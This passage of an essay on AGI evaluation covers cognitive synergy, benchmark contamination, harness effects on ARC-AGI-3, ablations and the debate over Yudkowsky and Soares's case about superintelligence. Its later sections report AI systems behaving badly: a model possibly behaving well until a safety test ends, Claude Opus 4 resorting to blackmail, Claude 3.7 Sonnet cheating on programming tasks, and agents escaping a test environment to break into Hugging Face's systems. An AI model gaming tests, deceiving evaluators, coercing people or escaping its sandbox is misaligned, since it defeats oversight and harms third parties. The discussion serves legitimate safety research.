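Richard Loosemore, who had previously argued that AGI is a complex-systems problem, agreed with Goertzel and Wigmore in a comment on their post. He made the point using a mechanism space, where each point x is one complete choice of a system's mechanisms. A function B maps x to a point B(x) in behaviour space that describes how the system behaves. A developer with a poorly working system x wants a slightly better one, y. Loosemore thought that x and y may be very far apart even when B(x) and B(y) are close together. A small improvement in behaviour could then require a massive change in mechanism, which the developer might never find.

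In an invented example, a system with one dial scores 40% with the dial at 10 and 45% with it at 90, but below 10% everywhere between 15 and 85. A developer who turns the dial a little at a time and keeps only the improvements will never get from 10 to 90. In a real system with thousands of settings, the developer wouldn't know that a better combination existed.

Loosemore's version is more pessimistic than Goertzel and Wigmore's, because a developer in his trap may not be making progress at all, while they worried mainly that outsiders couldn't see it. He expected trouble inside components as well as between them. His remedy was to keep the design as close as possible to the human mind, because evolution had already found, by trial and error, a region where small changes lead to small improvements. Goertzel agreed that most OpenCog modules were tricky inside too, but he thought careful analysis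 could produce a workable design, which developers could then tune.

### Tests that readers proposed

Several readers thought that a better test would solve the problem. Goertzel answered most of them in the comments and on an email list.

One suggestion was the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a sample of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compression programs, without getting any closer to AGI. He added that dramatic gains would be really hard, and that there might be nothing achievable in between.

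Russell Wallace argued that testers can learn little about general intelligence from a single test, so they should use many different tasks. An anonymous reader also wanted to measure progress by how many narrow problems an AGI could solve. Goertzel replied that if testers simply averaged the scores, an AGI wouldn't beat a collection of specialised programs until it was rather advanced. Adams and colleagues call using such a collection the "big switch statement" approach, after the programming instruction that picks one of several pieces of code to run. They noted, however, that if the tasks require learning, each specialised program would have to be able to learn a good deal.

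Tim Tyler proposed having a machine generate a large number of tests, as Shane Legg had reported doing. Goertzel objected that somebody still has to decide how much each kind of test counts, and that different weights would rank different systems first. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has the same problem, because its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine.

A robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house would interest Loosemore only if the same robot had learned its skills up to that point. Goertzel replied that a cheat could program in the finished skill and have the robot reveal it gradually. A developer who chooses the lessons could do this, but it is much harder if testers choose a new skill after the developer hands over the system, then measure how quickly the system learns it.

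Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, also want testers to measure learning over time instead of scoring a system once. They would record how much training and prior knowledge a system needs to reach a given level, how well it retains what it learned, and whether learning one task speeds up the next. With these measurements, an unfinished AGI could do worse than a narrow program on every task and still get credit for improving faster.

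Goertzel eventually accepted that one kind of test had promise. Testers would give several systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump and then improve steadily. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

### When a failing project pleads synergy

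A project with a hopeless design can use Goertzel and Wigmore's argument as easily as one with a sound design. Whenever a funder asks why the machine does so little, its makers can reply that two or three components are still missing. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this worry. They wrote that they weren't trying to avoid tests of their software, and that they would celebrate if anyone found a rigorous measure they could use to convince sceptics and funders.

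A project may argue from synergy that its design will perform poorly until all the parts work together. The argument is probably sincere, but an honest researcher with an unsound design could make it too. If sound and unsound designs do equally badly before they are finished, a poor result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the design is sound. The argument can therefore show that a poor result isn't evidence against the design, but people still need some other reason to believe in it.

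The plea should also become less convincing over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gives a design a 50% chance of being sound, and thinks a sound design would have had a 50% chance of working within fifteen years. If there is no working machine after fifteen years, the chance that the design is sound falls to one in three. The fall would be smaller if the project had little money, because even a sound design would probably be unfinished.

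Goertzel told the anonymous reader that people who accept a particular approach can measure progress within it. He thinks it is harder to find a measure that uses only the system's accomplishments. Outsiders who don't share his confidence in the approach can still examine the system's internals. Bieger and colleagues call this white-box testing and point out that testing the modules separately can be informative.

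*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited 25 modules in a program built around a language model, using a method registered in advance. Many of the modules had names taken from theories of the mind or brain. One, meant to coordinate two hemispheres, used a random number as its measure of originality. Another ran through 15 stages that ended in a single call to the language model, and computed seven intermediate results that nothing read. Modules for attention and neuromodulation contained real algorithms, but their results had no effect on the rest of the program. When the main module had no connection to an outside world, it recorded every action as a success.

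Anyone could learn that some of this program's parts were missing before it was finished. If its makers argued that its abilities depended on synergy between the parts, a funder could reply that some of those parts didn't exist. An audit can't settle the more interesting case, in which all the modules are real and connected but the machine still does little.

### What language models have shown since

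Large language models provide the best evidence so far on whether progress towards a general machine is visible along the way. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by saying AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither defined AGI. Some people had made similar claims about earlier models, and many researchers still disagree. But the measured performance of language models had been improving for years before such claims became common.

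Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first three values here come from its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

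The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. The index rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models, 12 between the next two and 16 between the last two. Epoch reports that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024. The models before this acceleration were not doing "very poorly". People were already using single models to translate, summarise and write code, jobs that used to need separate programs. The acceleration is therefore a poor match for the jump that synergy predicts, though someone who believes in synergy might call it a mild version.

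Goertzel's doubts about text compression have also held up poorly. A program that predicts text well can compress it, because it can use short codes for the words it expects. A language model's loss therefore also measures compression. Large models can't win the Hutter Prize, since its rules count the size of the program as well as the compressed file. But researchers did find plenty of intermediate progress in predicting text. It was steady enough to fit scaling laws to, and the models became more widely useful as their predictions improved.

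One result looks more like Goertzel's prediction. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. This is close to the test of unannounced tasks that he thought had promise. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard set-up.

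A score can jump like this even if the underlying ability rises smoothly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row. A system that gets each decision right 77% of the time succeeds on about 0.5% of tasks. At 94% it succeeds on 29%, and at 98% on 67%. This is the multiplicative version of the toy comparison, with decisions in place of components. So Goertzel may well have been right that a demanding test of learning stays near zero for a long time. But the models that scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 had already improved a great deal on other benchmarks, so observers could see progress before the jump.

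These results count against Goertzel and Wigmore's argument as a claim about every route to general machines. They don't settle whether it holds for designs like OpenCog, partly because each early language model was already a complete transformer. Later models were mostly larger, trained on more data or trained further, so their improvement doesn't show what happens when a system goes from six components to ten.

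Developers also improve the two kinds of system differently. Training adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together, so its parts adapt to each other automatically. This works only because small changes in the parameters usually cause small changes in behaviour, so large networks seem to be in one of the smooth regions that Loosemore hoped to find near the human brain. Programmers who combine a logic engine, an evolutionary search and several kinds of memory usually have no such procedure for the whole system, so they have to adjust the connections between these parts themselves and could still run into Loosemore's trap.

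Goertzel would dispute that the index measures progress towards AGI. In AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he says serious AGI researchers understand that scaling language models won't lead to full human-level AGI. If he is right, the improvements that have raised the index since 2023 may have brought AGI no closer than better chess programs did. Epoch's index can't refute him, because it is made of benchmarks, and researchers still don't agree on which benchmarks indicate general intelligence. Burnell and Kelly, writing for Google DeepMind in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), say there is a lack of empirical tools for judging general intelligence. But a model's progress becomes harder to describe as narrow as it learns to do more kinds of task.

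### OpenCog fifteen years later

OpenCog hasn't yet had its Sputnik moment. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the new version, Hyperon, as mostly a ground-up rewrite based on similar cognitive principles. An Alpha version came out in November 2025, when Goertzel said the framework still needed work (Mitchell, 2025, *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*). The milestones he named were fast, scalable versions of Atomspace, which stores the system's knowledge, and of its programming language, MeTTa. When Sandra (2025), a user of the project's forum, asked what the Alpha covered, the reply listed versions of Atomspace and MeTTa.

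These are tools for building a mind, so a benchmark for minds would have nothing to measure. Hyperon's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, still described the project as being at an "active pre-alpha stage" when version 0.2.10 was released in February 2026.

One would expect this record from an unsound design, but also from a sound one that a fairly small project has had to rebuild. A direct comparison with GPT-6 Astra would be unfair, because OpenAI could spend vastly more on it. Still, by the reasoning about time, fifteen years without a working general machine should make a funder somewhat less confident in the design than they would have been in 2011.

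Goertzel now seems more interested in measuring progress during development. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after the July 2026 AGI conference, he says that every component needs some adjustment on the way from promising early results to practical use. Adjusting dozens of components at once, "blindly mashed together into one agent", becomes an intractable optimization problem, he argues. He would rather start with a group of AI agents, score them on a battery of metrics and improve them incrementally under human guidance. For this to work, the scores have to respond to improvements long before the system is complete. If they do, outsiders could follow them too, and it would be much harder to blame missing components if the scores failed to rise.

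## What a successful demonstration proves about the theory behind it

A successful demonstration shows that a machine works on the tasks people watched it do. Its makers will usually also claim that the machine is generally intelligent and that it works for the reasons their theory gives. Either claim can be false even if the machine does everything they promised and nobody cheated. A failed demonstration can mislead people too, because a machine built on a correct theory may still lack something else it needs.

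### From a high score to general ability

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge in a Turing test types a remark, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exact exchange so far and types its next line. The machine could pass the test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

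Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 40 turns, the machine would need replies for 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a real machine that does well in long, unrestricted conversations must be doing something other than looking up replies. But if a benchmark has 500 questions and the answers are on the internet, a machine can get a perfect score with only 500 stored answers.

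Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Companies train on so much text that, as Nguyen points out, it is often unclear how much of a benchmark the text includes. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve half of the rest. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, although it would solve only 50% of new questions.

A score can also be too high even if the model has never seen an answer. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, mentions developers who create training data to suit a particular benchmark, and competitors who try the same test repeatedly. If 100 versions of a model each have a true success rate of 50% and make mistakes independently, luck alone should lift the best score on a 500-question test to about 56%.

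Another problem is shortcut learning, in which a neural network picks up a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test but not elsewhere. Nguyen cites a study of image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach. If nearly all the cows in a benchmark stand on grass, a classifier can score well by partly relying on the grass. Keeping the test photographs secret would not expose this, because the cows in them would probably be standing on grass too.

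SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, had faults that both raised and lowered scores. Its 500 problems come from real open-source software, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass a set of hidden tests. Although OpenAI had paid programmers to check the problems in 2024, an audit it published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of them in training. The audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, also found that at least 82 of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore fail despite writing correct code, or pass because it remembered the code that the tests expected. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

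### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize keeps some games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark hidden so nobody can memorise them. Developers could still train a model on many similar games. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on the benchmark in July 2026, Anthropic did not explain the improvement, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* called targeted training a plausible factor.

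GPT-6 Astra's score in September depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model a text version of each frame of the game and passes its chosen action back. It also controls how much of its earlier play and thinking the model can use on the next turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses:

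- On the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries these forward. Astra scored 62.7%.
- The provider adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9%.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models. Many people instead compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had used the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself.

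It is less clear which score better measures general ability. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. But the human testers could remember their own thoughts between moves, and a person who kept only a few notes would probably do much worse. The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra and its memory system can do together. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI.

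Even so, ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. People often have to learn skills, such as running a business, where none of this is true.

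Later results repeat the pattern. On 6 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%. These figures are provisional because they come from a small news site's account of the foundation's announcement. Faisal also says the foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

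### The wrong explanation for a method that worked

A high score is even weaker evidence for the theory behind a machine, because very different machines can get similar scores. ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of picture puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%. Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The comparison is rough because the two systems solved different sets of puzzles, but no one could tell from the scores alone which system came from a better theory of intelligence.

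Researchers can also be wrong about why their own method works. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization, a way to train neural networks faster. Each layer of a network receives numbers from the layer below. Training keeps changing the lower layer, so the range of numbers it sends up keeps shifting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, and thought it slowed training because the upper layer had to keep readjusting. Their remedy was to process the training examples in small batches and rescale each number:

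y = γ × (x − m)/s + β

Here x is the number one example produces, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that number across the batch, and γ and β are values the network learns. The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If four examples produce 2, 4, 6 and 8, then (x − m)/s is about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the lower layer doubles the four numbers, these results stay the same.

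Batch normalization let one image classifier reach its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy also showed, in a small network, that it made the layers' inputs steadier, but they did not show that steadier inputs caused the faster training.

Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image classifier in three versions:

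1. One had no batch normalization.
2. One had ordinary batch normalization.
3. One had batch normalization followed by random noise, whose average and spread changed at every training step.

The noise made the layers' inputs less steady than in the network without batch normalization. If the original explanation had been right, the noisy network should have lost most of the benefit. Instead it trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without.

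Santurkar and her colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so that training can safely take larger steps. Researchers still debate the explanation, but engineers kept the method, and transformers use a closely related one. The original mistaken explanation did little harm to people who only wanted to train the same kind of network, but it could have misled anyone who tried to invent a better method by making the inputs even steadier. A designer who uses a theory of AGI to plan the next machine runs the same risk.

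### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017, before Santurkar's experiment, Ali Rahimi used batch normalization as an example of what was wrong with machine learning. He was accepting an award at the field's largest conference for a paper he and Ben Recht had published ten years earlier. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said. Alchemists developed useful techniques for making glass, dyes and medicines, but they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect people's health or public debate. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why the methods work.

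Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes, steam engines and aircraft before anyone had a full theory of them, and that researchers should keep using methods that work while theorists catch up. He also said that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because they preferred methods with theoretical guarantees.

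LeCun is right that people can build something before they understand it, but his example of the steam engine also supports Rahimi's complaint about explanations. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out that an engine's temperatures limit its efficiency, while believing that heat was a fluid that engines could not use up. Physicists later kept the limit but rejected the fluid theory. The steam engines of Carnot's time worked, but they were not good evidence for his view of heat.

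Nguyen notes that doctors also use treatments they don't fully understand, yet nobody calls them alchemists. He thinks deep learning has a further problem, because several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose them only after seeing the results.

### Removing the part that gets the credit

Researchers usually check an explanation of a system's success with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the system and measure how much worse it does. If the score hardly changes, the part probably wasn't responsible for the success. *Winner's Curse?* (2018), which Rahimi co-wrote, recommends routine ablations.

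An ablation can show that a part helps without showing how. Removing batch normalization would slow training, which would seem to confirm Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation. Santurkar's experiment was more informative because it kept the method and removed only the stability in layer inputs that was supposed to make it work.

The effect of removing a part also depends on what remains. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Comparing the highest level with none amounts to an ablation of reasoning, and comparing the harnesses amounts to an ablation of OpenAI's memory features:

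| | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning effort | 98.6% | 62.7% |
| No reasoning effort | 96.7% | 35.2% |

Removing the reasoning lowered Astra's score by only 1.9 points with the adapter, but by 27.5 points on the standard harness. A researcher who had used only the adapter might have concluded that reasoning hardly matters. Scores close to 100% also leave little room for a difference to appear. More reasoning didn't always help, since on the standard harness Astra scored lower with low effort (17.5%) than with none.

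Ablations are especially hard to interpret in a machine that depends on cognitive synergy. Removing any one of several essential parts might ruin the machine, so each part would seem to deserve all the credit. If either of two parts can do a job, removing either one alone makes no difference, so both look useless. Researchers can remove parts in combination, but ten parts have 1,024 possible combinations. They should also readjust the remaining parts each time, because the makers chose the settings for the complete machine.

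### When failure doesn't refute the theory

Neural networks disappointed people for decades. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple one in 1958, and by the late 1980s LeCun had trained networks to read handwritten digits. But neural networks did poorly on photographs of everyday objects, and by the early 2000s most researchers in computer vision preferred other methods. Someone could reasonably have concluded that the theory behind neural networks was wrong.

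In 2012, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best rival. An answer counted as an error if the right category, out of 1,000, was not among the program's five best guesses. The network was of the same general type as Yann LeCun's well-known digit reader of 1998, but it had about 60 million parameters rather than about 60,000, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs rather than 60,000 images.

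Besides having more data and computing power, Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a simpler function for the artificial neurons, which made training several times faster. They also randomly switched neurons off during training so that the network would not rely too much on any of them, and averaged the answers of several networks for their winning entry. But people had already tried, and mostly given up on, the central idea of a many-layered network that learns its own features from labelled images.

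The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests one assumption alone, because scientists need others to derive a prediction, such as that their instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption is false, but the result doesn't show which. When an AI system fails, the fault may lie in the theory, the architecture, the variable content, the computer or the test itself.

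How much a failure counts against a theory depends on how confident people are that the machine had everything else it needed. As an invented example, suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being right, and a machine based on it will work only if the theory is right and the data and computers are adequate. If there is a 30% chance that they are adequate, a failure lowers the theory's chance of being right only to about 41%. If there is a 95% chance, a failure lowers it to about 5%.

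OpenAI faced Duhem's problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

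OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but it identified a specific fault, changed it and measured the result, which is much better than suggesting that something other than the model might be responsible. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, so the harness explained only part of the failure.

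Astronomers have made the same kind of defence with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later blamed another unknown planet for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found such a planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's defence was respectable both times because he said what was missing and other people could look for it. AGI researchers who blame a failure on missing data or components can do the same by stating how much they need and what the machine should then be able to do.

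### Demonstrations that can tell theories apart

A successful demonstration supports a theory only to the extent that the result would have been surprising if the theory were false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and "big bets" on several stages of training. The model's scores are good evidence that the combination worked, but they don't show which bets contributed.

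ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote its notes on the games in its own compact notation, almost like algebra, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. This observation could lead to a theory that Astra learns unfamiliar games so well because it turns them into symbols, much as Newell and Simon would have expected. So far this is an explanation after the fact, and Astra might do just as well with notes in ordinary English.

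A researcher who believed the explanation could test it on the standard harness, where the notes matter most. The researcher would first write down a prediction, for example that Astra will solve at least 60% of a set of new games with its own notation, but less than 30% if it has to write the same information in plain sentences. Nobody involved in training the model should have seen the games. If Astra scored 58% with plain sentences, it would be just as impressive, but the result would cast serious doubt on the theory about its notation.

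Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a high score alone is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If the whole predicted pattern, including the large drop, is 60% likely if the theory is true and 3% likely if it is false, the ratio is 20. The prediction has to be made before the test, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a theory that fits them.

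Finding tasks that a model can't have seen is difficult when companies train on much of what people have written. Hawkins suggests dividing the material by date. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin in 2008, which solved a problem by combining earlier research and needed no laboratory work. Developers would train a system only on text written before the paper, give it the paper's references, and see whether it could find an equivalent solution. He has not run this test, and it would require training a new model on much less text than companies now use. Developers could avoid training a new model by testing an existing one on problems that people solved only after its training had ended.

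Controls can also be expensive. Testing a change to how Astra writes its notes would cost about as much as another benchmark run, roughly $26,000 at ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. But researchers would have to retrain the model without a given part of its architecture or training to find out whether that part was responsible. They can do this cheaply with small models if they assume that the part matters equally in large ones. A company that already has a working model has little commercial reason to pay for a second full-sized one that it expects to be worse.

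## When building the system is itself the risk

The tests described so far could go badly without doing lasting damage. If Astra had lost every game in ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could have changed the model and tried again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people won't get a second try with a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

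1. A sufficiently capable system could do harm that nobody can undo, such as killing everyone.
2. Its behaviour while it is weak may not show how it will behave once it is strong.
3. People must therefore establish that it is safe before they build or run it.

Both premises are about what could happen, so anyone who accepts the conclusion must also think the risk is too large to take. The conclusion includes running the system because a finished model does nothing until someone runs it. But in reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives rewards for good results, developers have to run the model to finish building it.

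Yudkowsky's older claim that designers can sometimes know in advance that a design will work is separate from this argument. A researcher who thinks nobody can tell which designs will be intelligent has, if anything, more reason to worry, because a dangerous machine might arrive unexpectedly. The argument shows only that people need to know in advance that a machine is safe, and they may have no way to find out. If experts judge the safety of unbuilt machines as badly as they judged prompting techniques, the argument is a reason not to build the machine.

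Nguyen also treats safety differently from capability. He thinks that alignment, making a system pursue the aims its makers intend, requires understanding as well as good scores, partly because it concerns what a system must never do. A company can count the calls that a call-centre machine handles well, but not the disasters the machine would cause in situations that haven't arisen yet. Nguyen adds that researchers have no reliable general way to tell when a situation is too different from a network's training data for the network to handle.

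### Before and after

Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. The 2025 book distinguishes the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals from the later period when it would succeed if it tried. In the later period, engineers have to rely on ideas they could test only in the earlier one.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why good test results may not carry over to a more powerful AI. First, training may not produce the preferences that developers want. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Second, companies train chatbots until they sound friendly, so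 a friendly answer is weak evidence of what the model would do with more power.

As a made-up example, suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI has the intended aims. An AI with those aims would pass a safety test 99% of the time, and an AI with other aims would pass only 20% of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that the AI has the intended aims to 83%. But an AI with other aims might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. It would then also pass 99% of the time, so a pass would leave the chance at 50%.

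### The empiricist answer

The best-known recent reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They have a stake in the argument because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that one could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and would bring cookies either way. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody takes the possibility of poisoning seriously.

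They object to the 50% in the invented example. A tester who started out thinking there was a one in a million chance that the AI had hidden aims would still think so after an uninformative test. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely hidden aims are before any test.

Barnett and colleagues think training makes hidden aims unlikely. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They consider training closer to how a brain learns. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. But the child has a brain that evolved to learn from other people, so the example doesn't show that a network would acquire values as reliably.

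They also doubt that there will be a sharp line between AIs that people can easily switch off and AIs that can take over the world. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They argue that OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

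Some empiricists take a more general argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience and can't work it out by reasoning alone. On this view, people who have never observed a superintelligence can't know what one would do. Hume gave the example that Adam could not have inferred from the look of water that it would drown him. The example also shows the weakness of relying on experience here, because Adam would not have survived drowning to use what he learned.

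Hume's argument should make people less confident in any forecast, including the forecast that AI is safe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that later evidence will justify a 5% estimate of catastrophe can't consistently put the risk below 0.5% today (0.1 × 0.05).

*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 post by a departing member of that forum, contrasts AI risk with the risk from asteroids. Scientists studied asteroids by building telescopes, collecting meteorites and firing projectiles at high speed. The post recommends investigating AI in the same way and says that thought experiments are not evidence. A reader replied that experiments are great when they are possible, but that researchers may neglect important questions that are hard to test. Scientists could learn a lot about asteroids without a large one hitting Earth, and the empirical approach to AI depends on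 researchers being able to learn a lot about superintelligence without building it.

### Whether gradual progress helps

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticizes the book for describing accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. That choice would make sense if AI had a single threshold beyond which everyone dies, but according to the post, experience with AI so far doesn't suggest there is one.

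A comment on the post replies that the threshold lies between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Developers still have to apply lessons from failures before the threshold to systems beyond it, however gradually they approach it.

The comment is right about this, but gradual progress makes the task easier. Test scores were easier to predict when forecasters could study models with similar computing power, and the same may be true of behaviour. A developer who has watched a slightly weaker version for a year can judge the next system better than one who jumps from a chatbot to a superintelligence. The final step could still go wrong, particularly if an AI behaves differently once it has a realistic chance of getting its way.

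### What would change their minds

Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable because it makes no testable predictions about systems that exist before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do point out that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, which they say is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail and cheat, so the examples fit human drives better. A reader of their essay thought this missed the point, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as dangerous.

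Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that falsifiability is symmetric, because if pessimists and optimists expect the same behaviour from today's models, that behaviour can't refute either side. *Falsifiability is not symmetric* rejects this because a theory is falsifiable only if some test could contradict it. If one theory allows the sky to be any colour and another requires it to be blue, a green sky would refute only the second theory, so a blue sky should count in that theory's favour. By the same reasoning, optimists who predicted that trained models would be well behaved deserve some credit when the models are, and more than pessimists who said only that early models might behave well or badly.

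Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They want a theory that makes correct predictions about weaker systems. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, which responds to their essay, agrees with this demand. Barnett and colleagues also think the theory of unfriendly superintelligence most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. They would presumably take such plots seriously, but they don't say how many would change their minds.

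An AI's assurances that it is friendly would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares. Their argument implies that they would need good evidence about its internal state, or a tested theory that uses an AI's training to predict what it will want. Another year of helpful chatbots would therefore strengthen Barnett and colleagues' case but do little to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares.

Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Researchers can study the first question on weaker systems and will observe the third as it unfolds, but they can't safely test the second.

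### When a test escaped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test can therefore affect people who had no part in deciding to run it. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that researchers at several leading companies met afterwards to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly.

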